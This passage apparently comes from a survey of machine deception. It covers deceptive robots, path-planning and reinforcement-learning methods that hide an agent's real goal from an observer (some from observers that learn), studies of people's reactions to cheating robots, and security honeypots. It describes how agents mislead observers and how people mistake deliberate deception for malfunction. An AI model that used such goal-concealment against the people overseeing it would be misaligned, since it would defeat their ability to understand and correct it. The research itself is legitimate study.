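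The squirrel robot also needed less information about its target than the hiding robot did. It had no partner model and did not estimate what the competitor believed, or even check whether the competitor could see it. Its deception was therefore only functional. Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* describes these two projects and a third project for the US Navy, modeled on birds that mob predators.

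### Sorting the kinds of robot deception

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Shim and Arkin (2013) drew on biology and psychology to classify robot deception. They sorted it by whether the robot deceives a human or something else, whether the deception benefits the robot or the one deceived, and whether it works through the robot's body or its behaviour. These three distinctions give eight types.

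The hiding robot and the squirrel robot are of the same type because both used behaviour to deceive another machine for their own benefit. A soft robot that changes colour to match its surroundings deceives people through its body. A robot sheepdog that misleads sheep to steer the flock belongs with robots whose deception is meant to benefit those they deceive.

The scheme differs from Bond and Robinson's definition mainly by including deception that benefits the deceived, so it covers the rescue robot that their definition would have excluded. Holladay, who later worked on deceptive robot motion, cites Shim and Arkin among others for the view that robot deception has uses far beyond the military. The scheme does not classify deception by what the robot represents about its target, so a robot that calculates what a seeker will believe counts as the same type as one that follows a fixed rule.

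## Planning algorithms that conceal an agent's goal

Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot misled a seeker with fallen markers, and Shim and Arkin's squirrel robot did so by visiting empty stores. In the 2010s, planning researchers studied a more general case, in which an agent travels to its goal in full view and can mislead an observer only by its choice of route. Goal-recognition programs infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, and the researchers used the same calculations to find behaviour that would lead to a wrong inference.

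### Inferring a destination from a detour

An observer who assumes that an agent moves efficiently can ask how much of a detour it would have made if it were heading for each possible destination. The smaller the detour, the likelier the destination. Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner turned this idea into a general method in 2010, using ordinary planning software to compute the costs. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, use a simpler version for movement on a map. If s is the start, n the agent's current position and g a possible goal, they calculate

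costdif(s, g, n) = optc(n, g) − optc(s, g),

where optc(x, y) is the cost of the cheapest route from x to y. The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most likely.

Suppose a van sets out across open ground towards a real goal 10 units away. A decoy is 8 units from the start and 6 from the real goal, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. After driving 5 units straight towards the decoy, the van is 3 units from it and about 6.7 from the real goal. Its distance from the decoy has fallen by 5 units and its distance from the real goal by only about 3.3, so the decoy looks like the more likely destination.

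The formula uses only the start and the current position, not the route between them. Before the agent moves, a planner can therefore work out which goal will look most likely at every point on the map.

### Motion that points to the wrong goal

A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles faces the same problem. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, extend a model that they first published in 2014. Let V_G(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position x. When the robot has moved from S to Q, the observer gives G a probability proportional to

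exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)).

The full formula also includes the cost of the motion so far, which cancels out because it is the same for every goal. The exponent is the negative of the cost difference. If cost is distance, an observer would give the van's decoy a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + e^3.3), or about 85%. For the robot, Dragan and colleagues used a cost based on squared speed, which favours smooth, direct motion.

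The robot chooses the motion ξ that minimises

∫ P(G_real | ξ up to time t) dt,

which is the probability of the real goal added up over the whole motion. Dragan and colleagues also wrote objectives for three strategies that people had used when asked to draw deceptive motions:

- *Exaggerating* motion maximises the probability of a chosen decoy. With only two possible goals, this is the same as minimising the probability of the real one.
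- *Switching* motion points to the decoy in the first and third quarters of the movement and to the real goal in the second and fourth.
- *Ambiguous* motion keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close together as possible.

Exaggeration is a form of simulation because it shows a false goal, while ambiguity is a form of dissimulation. Dragan and colleagues compare switching to dazzling, Bell and Whaley's term for hiding something by confusing the observer.

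The program starts with the direct motion and repeatedly bends it slightly in whatever way improves the objective. This takes less than a second, even for an arm with seven joints. But the method favours smooth curves, so it can't produce the abrupt changes of direction that a professional animator used. It may also stop at a motion that no small change would improve, even though a very different one would be better.

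Dragan and Srinivasa had previously worked on legible motion, which makes a robot's goal clear to people as early as possible. When there are two possible goals, the objective for legible motion is the objective for exaggeration with its sign reversed. A robot that can calculate how deceptive a motion is can also use that calculation to avoid misleading people by accident. Later researchers continued to link legibility and deception. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which deals with several observers at once, describes hiding a goal as the inverse of legibility.

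These motions, like the hiding robot's false trail, are intentional deception only in the minimal sense that the program calculates what an observer will believe.

### How close a path can get before it reveals its goal

Masters and Sardina wanted to know how long such a deception can last. They call a step truthful if the real goal is more likely than every other goal at that step, and deceptive otherwise. A tie counts as deceptive because the observer still cannot pick out the real goal. Every path ends truthfully, because the observer sees the agent stop. The last deceptive point is the last place on the path where the real goal is not yet the single most likely one. A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful.

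Counting steps is a poor way to compare last deceptive points, because an agent could circle a decoy indefinitely without getting anywhere. In an example from the paper, one path deceives until step 312 but then has 200 steps to go in plain sight, while another deceives only until step 203 but then has just 10 left. Masters and Sardina consider the path with 10 steps left more deceptive. They measure progress by path completion,

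pcomp(n) = optc(s, g) − optc(n, g),

which is how much closer to its real goal g the agent has come, however far it has travelled.

There is a limit to how much of the journey an agent can complete deceptively. Let a be the optimal cost from the start to the real goal, b the optimal cost from the start to the decoy, and c the optimal cost from the real goal to the decoy. Somewhere on the cheapest route between the two goals is a tipping point where both are equally likely. If it lies at a distance β from the real goal, it is c − β from the decoy. Setting the cost differences equal gives

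β − a = (c − β) − b, so β = (c + a − b) / 2.

For the van, a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6, so β = 4. The tipping point is 4 units from the real goal and 2 from the decoy, and the cost difference for each goal is −6 there. Any point less than 4 units from the real goal is more than 2 units from the decoy, so the real goal is more likely, whatever route the van took. The last 4 units of every route therefore reveal the real goal, and the van can complete at most 6 of its 10 units deceptively.

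With several decoys, the smallest β sets the limit. The decoy nearest to the real goal is not always the most useful. For example, a decoy 7 units from the van's goal but 12 from its start would reduce the radius to 2.5. On a map made of separate locations, the path becomes truthful slightly earlier if no location lies exactly at the tipping point.

In goal recognition design, which Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced in 2014, a designer changes a layout so that agents reveal their goals sooner. A barrier might force travellers bound for two different gates to separate at the entrance instead of halfway down a hall. Keren and colleagues score a layout by the greatest distance an agent can travel without revealing its goal. But Masters and Sardina point out that if honest routes separate early, a deceiver can also start pointing unambiguously to a decoy early.

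### What a deceptive path costs

Masters and Sardina tested four deceptive strategies on 50 problems set on video-game maps, each with three extra possible goals at random locations. They compared the strategies with the ordinary shortest path and checked how many paths were deceptive at various points on the way to the radius.

| Route | Average cost | Deceptive at 10% of the way | Deceptive at 50% | Deceptive at 99% |
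|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78% | 40% | 12% |
| By way of the decoy | 375.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Straight to the tipping point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 92% | 76% | 74% |
| The same, but leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| The same, but avoiding all truthful steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Paths that went by way of the decoy all stayed deceptive up to the radius, but they were 74% longer than the shortest path. Paths that avoided truthful steps also stayed deceptive up to the radius and were only 15% longer. Finding such a path took about 700 times as much computation as finding the direct route to the tipping point, although preparing a map of probabilities in advance would remove most of the difference.

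Even shortest paths were often deceptive at first, which must have been because of ties. An agent on a shortest path reduces its distance to the real goal as fast as possible, so no other goal can have a lower cost difference. But another goal can have an equal one while the path is also the shortest way towards it.

The van example shows why deception can add so little distance. The direct route to the van's goal is 10 units long, and the route by way of the decoy is 14. If the van instead drives straight to the tipping point and then straight to its goal, it travels about 8.2 + 4 = 12.2 units, and the decoy looks more likely than the real goal until the turn. A deceptive path only has to keep the real goal from looking most likely, so it doesn't need loops or sudden reversals. The shortest way to do this may be a small, steady deviation, which an observer watching for erratic movement would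 miss.

### Observers who suspect a trick

Masters and Sardina assume that the observer is rational, meaning that it expects efficient movement, and naive, meaning that it does not expect deception. They consider this reasonable for a first or only encounter. Even then, a person may be harder to fool than their model. If the van drove up to the decoy and carried on without stopping, a person would rule the decoy out. The model would still assign the decoy a higher probability than the real goal until the van reached the tipping point, because it does not consider where the van has been.

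An observer who knew that the van avoided truthful steps could infer that, of the two possible goals, the one that looked less likely was real. The direct route to the tipping point is less vulnerable to this inference. The radii of the two goals add up to c, so they share one tipping point, and a van using this strategy would take the same route there whichever goal was real. Even an observer who knew the strategy would learn nothing about which goal was real until the van turned.

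Masters and Sardina describe a 2005 experiment that had already used ambiguity this way in planning drone flights. The drones scouted a route for ground forces by flying over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defenders had to guess which one the forces would use. Exaggeration is less reliable than ambiguity. In one of Dragan and colleagues' experiments, it lost much of its effect on people who saw it repeatedly.

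Deception also fails if the observer expects too little efficiency from the agent. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) gave their planner a setting for how efficiently the observer expects the agent to move. If the observer expects random wandering, no movement changes what the observer believes, so the planner takes the shortest path. At intermediate settings, the agent has to go closer to the decoy to be convincing.

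Their method uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution overall, whereas Dragan and colleagues' method improves a motion step by step. The linear programming method can also handle uncertain travel times. On a map of Manhattan, an agent that had to arrive within 30 minutes with 80% probability took a shortest route, but when allowed 40 minutes, it had time to pretend to head for the decoy.

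Savas and colleagues recruited 320 people to guess an agent's goal on a small map with obstacles. Paths from Savas and colleagues' method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as paths from Dragan and colleagues' method. Going by way of a decoy, as Masters and Sardina had suggested, also worked well. It failed in a second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, because the nearest decoy lay on the shortest path. However, Masters and Sardina's formula doesn't always select the nearest decoy. Savas and colleagues tested the simplest of Masters and Sardina's strategies, but not the one that avoids truthful steps.

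### From routes to other tasks

A robot can also conceal what it is making or moving. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers an observer who receives only partial information about each action. In its toy-block example, the observer can tell whether a robot has lifted a block from the table or from another block, but not which block it is. A plan is k-ambiguous if everything the observer detects is consistent with at least k possible goals, and j-legible if that is consistent with at most j. Much the same algorithm finds both kinds of plan, so here too one model can be used to hide a goal or to make it clear.

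Concealment usually required longer plans with what Kulkarni and colleagues call "time-wasting" actions. In one example, a robot could put block A on block B in six actions. To leave three goals possible, the planner added six more, in which the robot picked up and put down other blocks after it had finished the job.

They also demonstrated the method on a real robot that added sugar to a cup while hiding from a person whether it was adding sugar or salt. The robot asked the person to stir, then picked up an unlabelled container of sugar. In the legible version, the robot asked the person to pass a labelled container. In the robot's model of the task, stirring fully distracts the person, but the demonstration did not test whether it distracts real people.

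The ambiguity holds only if the observer can't see how the planner works. Otherwise, the observer could run the planner for each goal and compare the results, so Kulkarni and colleagues suggest adding random noise. According to *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (Price, Pereira and colleagues, 2023), another planner that Kulkarni worked on generates the same plan whichever goal is real and departs from it only at the last possible moment, much as the van turns at the tipping point.

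Price and colleagues don't count such ambiguity as deception, since the observer correctly believes that the real goal is one of several. They call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan for the real goal from the current state, and deceptive otherwise. Several of their strategies use landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet, such as picking up the key to a locked room. An agent can suggest a false goal by first meeting that goal's landmarks.

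Researchers tested twelve strategies, and the simple strategy of going to a decoy first, on 30 problems involving block stacking, package delivery and movement through locked rooms. In the delivery problems, optimal plans had an average cost of 13.7, and a goal-recognition program failed to rank the real goal first during 44% of the plan. Plans that first achieved the decoy goal whose landmarks were most similar to the real goal's had an average cost of 22.3 and raised that share to 90%. Across all three kinds of problem, plans with higher costs tended to be more deceptive.

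Their definition has the advantage of not depending on a particular observer, but its results can differ from what observers conclude. Optimal plans contain no deceptive actions by this definition, yet in the locked-room problems the same program failed to rank the real goal first during 72% of the optimal plan.

### Hiding what an agent was trained to want

In reinforcement learning, a reward function defines an agent's goal by giving it points for certain outcomes. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to hide which of several reward functions an agent was following. They trained the agent on the real reward function and on each false one to estimate how good every action would be for each goal, then combined these estimates in two ways.

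An agent using the ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal, and picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain. It stops considering a false goal once pursuing it would no longer make sense. The irrationality model instead gives each action a score

(1 − α) × value for the real goal + α × irrationality,

where irrationality is high if the agent's behaviour so far makes little sense for any of the goals. At α = 0 the agent behaves honestly.

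Both models made the real goal harder for a goal-recognition program to identify. But at the higher setting of α, some paths were more than four times as long as the honest path. Liu and colleagues also scored how far the most likely false goal was ahead of the real one. Honest agents averaged −0.24, ambiguous agents −0.16, and irrational agents −0.13 or −0.009, depending on α. All the averages are negative, so the agents mostly hid their goal without making a false one look more likely.

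Liu and colleagues then told 69 people that an agent might be hiding its destination and asked them to guess it. After a quarter of the path, the guesses were little better than chance. People were less accurate than the program even about honest agents. Early on, they tended to rate a false goal as more likely than the honest agent's real one, presumably because they suspected deception. Warning people about deception can therefore make honest behaviour harder to interpret. However, the participants had little incentive to guess well.

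In deceptive reinforcement learning, the agent learned only how to reach each goal. The researchers wrote the rule that used this knowledge to conceal the agent's real goal, whereas Facebook's negotiating programs had no such rule. So despite the method's name, the agent did not discover deception during training.

### Observers who plan and learn

In most of this research, the observer does not respond to the deception. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, made the observer a player in a game. An attacker travels to one of two goals, and for each unit of distance the attacker travels, a defender assigns one unit of resources to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its real goal. Both players know that the attacker may be bluffing, and the researchers looked for pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better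 by changing only its own strategy.

The defender uses a simple strategy that tracks only the attacker's progress towards the goal that was likelier at the outset. If a step of length w brings the attacker closer to that goal than ever before, by an amount p, the defender assigns the resources there with probability p/w, and otherwise to the other goal. An attacker that starts 3.5 units from the likelier goal and is heading there will face 3.5 units of resources on average, whichever route it takes, as long as it avoids the other goal. The attacker does no better than if the defender had known its goal from the start.

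An attacker bound for the less likely goal can gain if the first 4 units of its shortest route also lead straight towards the likelier goal, because the defender spends those 4 units in the wrong place. This works only because attackers bound for the likelier goal sometimes take longer routes, so the defender cannot infer the goal from a detour. As with a bluff in Kuhn's poker, the agent that takes the detour breaks even, and the gain comes when the attacker is bound for the less likely goal.

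Other recent planners improve the agent but still assume a passive observer. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) plans only a few steps at a time, for one agent or a group. The agent gives each short path a cost C that combines progress with deception, then picks a path at random with probability proportional to e^(−λC). The method needs no training and can adjust if the agent's goal or surroundings change on the way. However, it still assumes that the observer expects the shortest path and never revises that expectation.

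In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the observer learn over 400 trips to the same goal. The observer, a small neural network first trained on non-deceptive paths, received about half of the path on each trip, predicted which of five goals was real, and was then trained on the correct answer. Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model worked well at first, but it kept producing similar paths, which the observer soon learned to recognise. Adjusting the agent's behaviour after every trip did not solve the problem, because each adjustment was based on the observer as it was before its latest update.

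Cao and colleagues' own planner also adjusts after every trip, but every second trip it revises the starting point for these adjustments to account for how the observer tends to change. Its paths kept changing over the 400 trips, and the observer consistently gave the real goal a lower probability than with any other method. In a further test, pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer rated most likely. They caught it more often as the observer gained experience, whatever method the agent used, but the capture rate rose more slowly with the new planner. After each trip, the agent also learned what probability the observer had given to every goal, which a real adversary would be unlikely to reveal.

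## Experiments on how people respond to deceptive robots

From about 2010, researchers in human-robot interaction studied how people react to deceptive robots, mostly by having participants play short games with a robot that cheated or misled them. A participant might trust the robot less, enjoy the game more or conclude that the robot was broken.

### A robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors

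In *No Fair!!* (2010), Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati had people at Yale University play 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot that resembles an infant. Hart describes three versions of the game in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*. In one, Nico played fairly. In another, it declared itself the winner of three rounds it had lost or tied. In the third, it also changed its hand to the winning shape.

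Players found the fair robot boring. They took the false announcements for a malfunction but saw the change of hand as cheating. They were also more engaged with the robot that changed its hand, and more inclined to treat it as an agent, something that acts on its own intentions. One of the researchers was operating the robot from out of sight.

Players could see both hands, so neither kind of cheating was likely to deceive them about the game. The experiment therefore shows when people believe a robot wants to win, but not whether a robot can fool them.

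Researchers at Yale ran follow-up experiments to find out why cheating had this effect. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 study by Litoiu and colleagues in which a robot cheated to win, lose or tie. People were more likely to consider it an agent when it cheated to win, so breaking the rules alone did not explain the effect.

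Yasuda and colleagues then compared cheating with other bad behavior. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds of a game with a robot. In two of the rounds, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or stretched its hand, depending on the group. People who saw it cheat spoke an average of 35% of all their words in those two rounds, compared with 15% for insults, 10% for swearing and 7% for stretching. Two rounds are 6.7% of the game, so stretching prompted no extra talk. The difference between cheating and insults fell just short of statistical significance. In a survey after the game, players rated the cheating robot less fair and less honest than any of the others, and one complained of its "smug attitude".

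In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues compared a cheating robot with a cheating person. They showed 179 people videos of the board game Battleship, in which players call out shots at ships they cannot see. In the dishonest videos, a human or robot player moved a ship out of the line of fire and reported a miss. This deceived the opponent but not the viewers, who rated the player on a scale from 1 to 7.

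| Rating | Honest human | Dishonest human | Honest robot | Dishonest robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating reduced trust in the human and the robot by about the same amount, but it made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less intelligent. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers compared each player with what they expected of a typical human or robot.

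### A robot that pretended to be slow

Terada and Ito (2011), in *Can Humans Be Deceived by a Robot*, used a Japanese children's game, Darumasan ga Koronda. One player chants with their back turned while the others creep forward, then turns to catch anyone still moving. The robot first gave the impression that it was unintelligent and could not chant or move quickly. When its behaviour changed unexpectedly, players felt that it had deceived them. Unlike Nico's cheating, this trick depended on a false belief, because players who knew how fast the robot was would have been more careful. Terada and Ito had raised the same question in a 2010 conference paper, *Can a Robot Deceive Humans?*

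Researchers took the feeling of being deceived as evidence that people were treating the robot as something with intentions. Terada and Ito (2011) explain the reasoning in *HAI for Deceiving People* (HAI stands for human-agent interaction). People usually predict what a machine will do from what it was designed to do, and what another person will do from what that person wants. When a machine does something unexpected, an observer can decide that it is faulty, but may start looking for an intention if a fault doesn't explain the behaviour. This fits the results for Nico, because a camera error could explain a wrong announcement but is unlikely to explain a hand changing to exactly the winning shape.

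### A referee that favoured the losers

In *A Deceptive Robot Referee in a Multiplayer Gaming Environment* (2011), Vázquez, May and colleagues tried a deception they hoped players would not notice. The robot was a turntable with vibrating plastic fruits and a corkscrew figure that acted as referee. Four players competed to press a button first when a particular fruit vibrated. The winner ate grapes and the losers ate pieces of carrot. If several players pressed at nearly the same time, the robot declared the one who had lost most often the winner. The researchers expected that closer results would keep people playing and that players would trust a machine's timing over their own.

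Vázquez, Carter and colleagues report in *Methods for Studying Group Interactions in HRI* (2017) that the more suspicious players were, the more they felt that the robot was malfunctioning, even when it noticeably altered the results. After the researchers revealed the deception, some players approved of it, while others lost interest because they thought it unfair. Players also accepted lying by this robot more readily than lying by robots in general. The stakes were low, although one player wanted to stop eating carrots and asked the others to let him win.

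### How people would make a robot deceive

Dragan and colleagues ran seven studies of how people design deceptive motion and how they react to it. In the first, six volunteers and a professional animator drew paths for a disc on a screen that would mislead an observer about which of two goals it was heading for. In 67% of the volunteers' drawings, the disc exaggerated its movement towards the wrong goal. Most of these paths went over the top of that goal, often circling it, which some volunteers called "hovering". In another 14% of drawings, the disc switched between pointing to one goal and the other, in 7% it went directly to the wrong goal first, and in about 5% it kept its goal ambiguous.

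Volunteers disagreed about how fast the disc should move. Most of those who mentioned speed wanted it to dart to its real goal at the end, before an observer could react. Others wanted it to move slowly, because people who don't know where they are going tend to wander.

In a similar study, six other people reached for real objects across a table while a motion-capture system recorded their arms. Three exaggerated their movements towards the wrong object. One moved towards it normally, arguing that exaggeration would make an opponent suspicious.

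The percentages come from only six people, who often changed strategy between scenes to try something new. These figures indicate which deceptions come to mind easily, but people whose deception had to succeed might choose differently.

### Whether observers were fooled

To test the drawings, Dragan and colleagues showed each of 234 people online one clip, which stopped early, midway or late in the motion, and asked them to guess the goal. A volunteer's path, the animator's path and a path computed by the researchers' program all led to more wrong guesses than a straight line. The volunteer's hovering path hid the goal longest. When the clip stopped late, 65% of those watching the program's smoother path identified the goal.

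The researchers showed another 313 people one clip each to compare the program's three strategies. Exaggeration fooled the most viewers, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal, although it was moving straight down the middle. Price and colleagues don't count ambiguity as deception, but it left some of these viewers confident of the wrong goal.

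The researchers then had a robot arm reach for one of two bottles, and 120 people online guessed its target from clips. The deceptive reach caused many more wrong guesses than the direct one. Viewers reasoned much as the planning formulas assume. Some wrote that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if the other bottle had been its target. When the arm turned towards its real target, some explained the detour as an adjustment it needed to get into position.

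### Trick or mechanical necessity

In the sixth study, twelve people played in person against a robot arm. They had to work out which bottle it was reaching for and take that bottle first. After two practice rounds in which it reached directly for a bottle, the robot made a deceptive reach. Players rated the robot on seven-point scales before and after that round.

Players rated the robot higher as an opponent and trusted it less, and both changes were statistically significant. They also found it more engaging, but this result is not significant after correcting for testing four ratings at once. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.75 points, which was not significant (p = 0.11), although the paper's discussion lists it among the significant increases. No comparison group played a third honest round, so some of the change might have come from playing another round or losing a bottle. One player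 trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Others said they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them.

The researchers also asked whether the robot had misled the players on purpose. Seven said it had and five said it hadn't. Of those five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three thought the arm had to move that way, for example because "it had to stretch its arm out". In fact, the program had chosen the motion by calculating what an observer would infer from it. Dragan and colleagues conclude that some people explain deceptive behaviour away because they don't believe a robot can deceive intentionally.

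Five of the twelve players rejected the possibility of deliberate deception, even though the question raised it. With so few people, the true share who would deny the intention could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. But the finding is more credible than this one sample would make it, because people reacted the same way to quite different robots. Nico's opponents thought false announcements were a malfunction, and players who suspected the referee tended to think it was broken.

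Their explanations were reasonable, since robots often break down and robot arms move in odd ways. The two who blamed a programmer were partly right, because the researchers had decided that the robot should deceive. But people who mistake deception for a fault have little reason to expect the robot to deceive them again. Trust appeared to fall more among players who saw the deception as intentional, though Dragan and colleagues call this comparison very preliminary. If the difference is real, a robot that people think incapable of deception could deceive them more than once without losing much of their trust.

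### Deceiving the same person six times

People are harder to fool repeatedly if they see the outcome each time. In the seventh study, 51 people online watched six motions of the disc, guessed its goal halfway through each and then saw where it went. One group saw only exaggerated motion towards the wrong goal, another saw only ambiguous motion, and a third saw a mixture of exaggerated and honest motions.

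On the first motion, exaggeration fooled everyone who saw it, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth, exaggeration was significantly less effective than ambiguity. When there are only two goals, viewers can work out the real one if the robot always points to the other. Over the whole study, ambiguity fooled about half of the viewers.

Suppose that a robot has two possible goals and its motion points to the wrong one with probability q. An observer who trusts the motion will be wrong with probability q, and one who assumes the other goal will be wrong with probability 1 − q. An observer who knows q will choose the option with the smaller chance of error, so the robot can fool that observer at most half the time, by setting q = 1/2.

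The mixture fooled people more than half the time, and significantly more often than either of the other strategies, because people kept believing the motion. The schedule also helped, because four of the six motions were deceptive, so a person who believed every motion would have been wrong 67% of the time. Dragan and colleagues expect the advantage over ambiguity to disappear in a much longer series of motions.

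### Trust outside the game

In these experiments, people met an unfamiliar robot once, had almost nothing at stake and usually gave their ratings within minutes. Some of the extra engagement may have come from surprise at a robot doing something new, and Ullman and colleagues suggested testing this with repeated meetings. Independent replication is also limited, because Brian Scassellati and a changing group of colleagues ran all four Yale studies of cheating.

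Another laboratory found some support for the idea that deception can make a game more enjoyable. In *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues had 78 people defend four towers from a mobile robot that tried to knock one down. To decide when to feign an attack, the robot used a modified version of Wagner and Arkin's test for when to deceive. Most players who faced a deceptive robot thought it could deceive, and the deception added to the fun they reported. The researchers point out that players expect tricks in such a game and so don't blame the robot. People may be less forgiving of a robot that deceives them at work or at home.

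The early finding that trust falls fits later research showing that trust is hard to restore. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes experiments in a simulated warehouse, where a robot let people down three times and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored people's belief in its ability or integrity. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology after a scripted failure only partly repaired trust, and improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their belief in its competence. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective strategies.

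Most research on trust repair concerns robots that make mistakes, and people may judge lies differently. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites an experiment by Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped when people attributed an error to incompetence. If the same is true of lies, a robot might recover trust more easily after a lie that people mistake for a fault than after one they recognise. Rogers, Webber and Howard's *Lying about lying* (2023) is one of the few studies of trust repair after deliberate deception, and it uses a high-stakes scenario.

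Whether people accept a lie also depends on what it is about. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie* (2024) reports a study in which almost 500 people judged three scenarios. They accepted a robot that lied about the outside world to spare someone pain, but not one that lied about its own capabilities. This is consistent with the robot referee study, in which players judged the referee's lies more leniently than lying by robots in general. PsyPost's *Robots that lie* reports that people tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for the unacceptable deceptions. Similarly, two of the twelve players in Dragan and colleagues' study attributed the robot arm's misleading reach to a programmer.

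## Honeypots and decoys in computer security

Computer security is the only field where deceptive machines came into regular, large-scale use. A honeypot, or decoy for intruders, can be a whole computer or just an account or a file. It deceives people who have no right to be there, on its owner's behalf. Because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, almost any contact with one suggests an intruder.

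### Invented files and an imaginary computer

In August 1986 an accounting program at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California failed to balance its books because an intruder had added an account without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Stoll, an astronomer who worked on the laboratory's computers, and several colleagues let the intruder carry on while they printed every keystroke and tried to trace the calls. Over ten months they watched the intruder try to enter about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30.

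The trace led to a city in Germany, but the intruder rarely stayed connected for more than a few minutes, and telephone technicians needed longer to find the exact line. Stoll's group therefore invented memos as bait. The intruder had been searching for words such as "nuclear" and "sdi", the initials of the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US missile defence programme, so the memos were about computers for that programme and were full of government jargon. The group added form letters offering more documents by post from a fictitious secretary. An alarm showed who opened the files.

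The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the imaginary secretary, asking for "classified information" and a place on the mailing list. Stoll's group concluded that the intruder in Germany was passing on the files' contents and that this was attempted espionage.

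Stoll's group placed a few false files on real computers, but Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories had to simulate most of a computer. In January 1991 an intruder using a stolen account at Stanford University tried to exploit an old flaw in mail software to get the password file from AT&T's internet gateway. The gateway no longer had the flaw but was set up to look as if it did, and Cheswick sent the intruder a false file whose passwords, once cracked, read "why are you wasting your time".

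Five days later the intruder returned and sent commands to create a new account. In *An Evening with Berferd*, Cheswick recalls simulating the computer by hand, working out what each command would have done and producing the results. To keep the responses consistent, Cheswick made a numbered list of decisions about the imaginary machine. The machine was badly run, for example, which explained the flaw, and terribly slow, which gave Cheswick time to respond. When the intruder ordered the machine to delete all its files, Cheswick took the gateway down for a while and left a message about a disk crash. The intruder kept trying for another week or so, even when replies came only about twice a day.

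Cheswick and colleagues then built what they called the Jail, a closed-off part of a real machine with a fake file system and a log of everything the intruder typed. They did not find it very convincing, but the intruder seemed to accept its oddities as part of a strange gateway. From the Jail, the intruder attacked more than a hundred sites, only three of which noticed and followed up. The intruder's calls came from the Netherlands, where breaking into computers was still legal. Cheswick decided that the Jail had been educational but "not worth the effort", because it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. Cheswick thought it would be better to use a throwaway machine with real security holes and a second machine to record what happened on it.

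### Simple and realistic honeypots

Cohen (1998), in *The Deception ToolKit*, announced free software that automated part of what Cheswick had done by hand. The software made a computer appear to have many well-known weaknesses and answered each attack with the output a vulnerable machine would produce. An attacker might spend hours cracking a false password file while the owner watched. The toolkit's home page, *Deception Toolkit*, predicts that if enough people used the software, attackers would need 100 times the effort to break in. It also describes a way for a machine to announce that it is running a deception. Cohen expected that the announcement alone would eventually drive many attackers away.

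Security engineers call a honeypot like this low-interaction, because an intruder can do only what the scripts allow. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer organisation founded in 1999, instead built networks of ordinary computers, with nothing imitated, and recorded what intruders did there. The project's *Know Your Enemy* (2001) explains that its members wanted to study attackers' tools, tactics and motives. According to a chapter from their book, InformIT's *Honeynet Project*, existing products did not suit them, partly because experienced attackers might recognise a product and leave.

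| | Low-interaction honeypot | High-interaction honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder finds | Scripts that imitate a few services | Real operating systems and programs |
| What the owner can record | Where attacks come from, the passwords intruders try and their first commands | Whole break-ins, including new tools and what intruders do afterwards |
| Main drawback | The imitation ends where the script ends | An intruder may use the machine to attack others |

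A low-interaction honeypot is usually enough for an owner who wants an alarm. A researcher who wants to discover new attack methods needs something closer to a real machine, because nobody can script responses to an attack they have never seen.

### Ten real machines and ten decoys

Suppose that a network has ten real machines and ten decoys that look exactly like them. An intruder who picks three different machines at random avoids every decoy with probability

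10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105.

The owner therefore gets at least one alarm about 89.5% of the time. But if the intruder can recognise eight of the decoys and leave them alone, only two remain among the ten real machines, and the probability of avoiding them becomes

10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10 ≈ 0.545.

The owner still has ten decoys, but the intruder now has a better than even chance of escaping notice. A decoy's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the real thing, which is hard to judge without testing it on people.

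### Attack teams at a national laboratory

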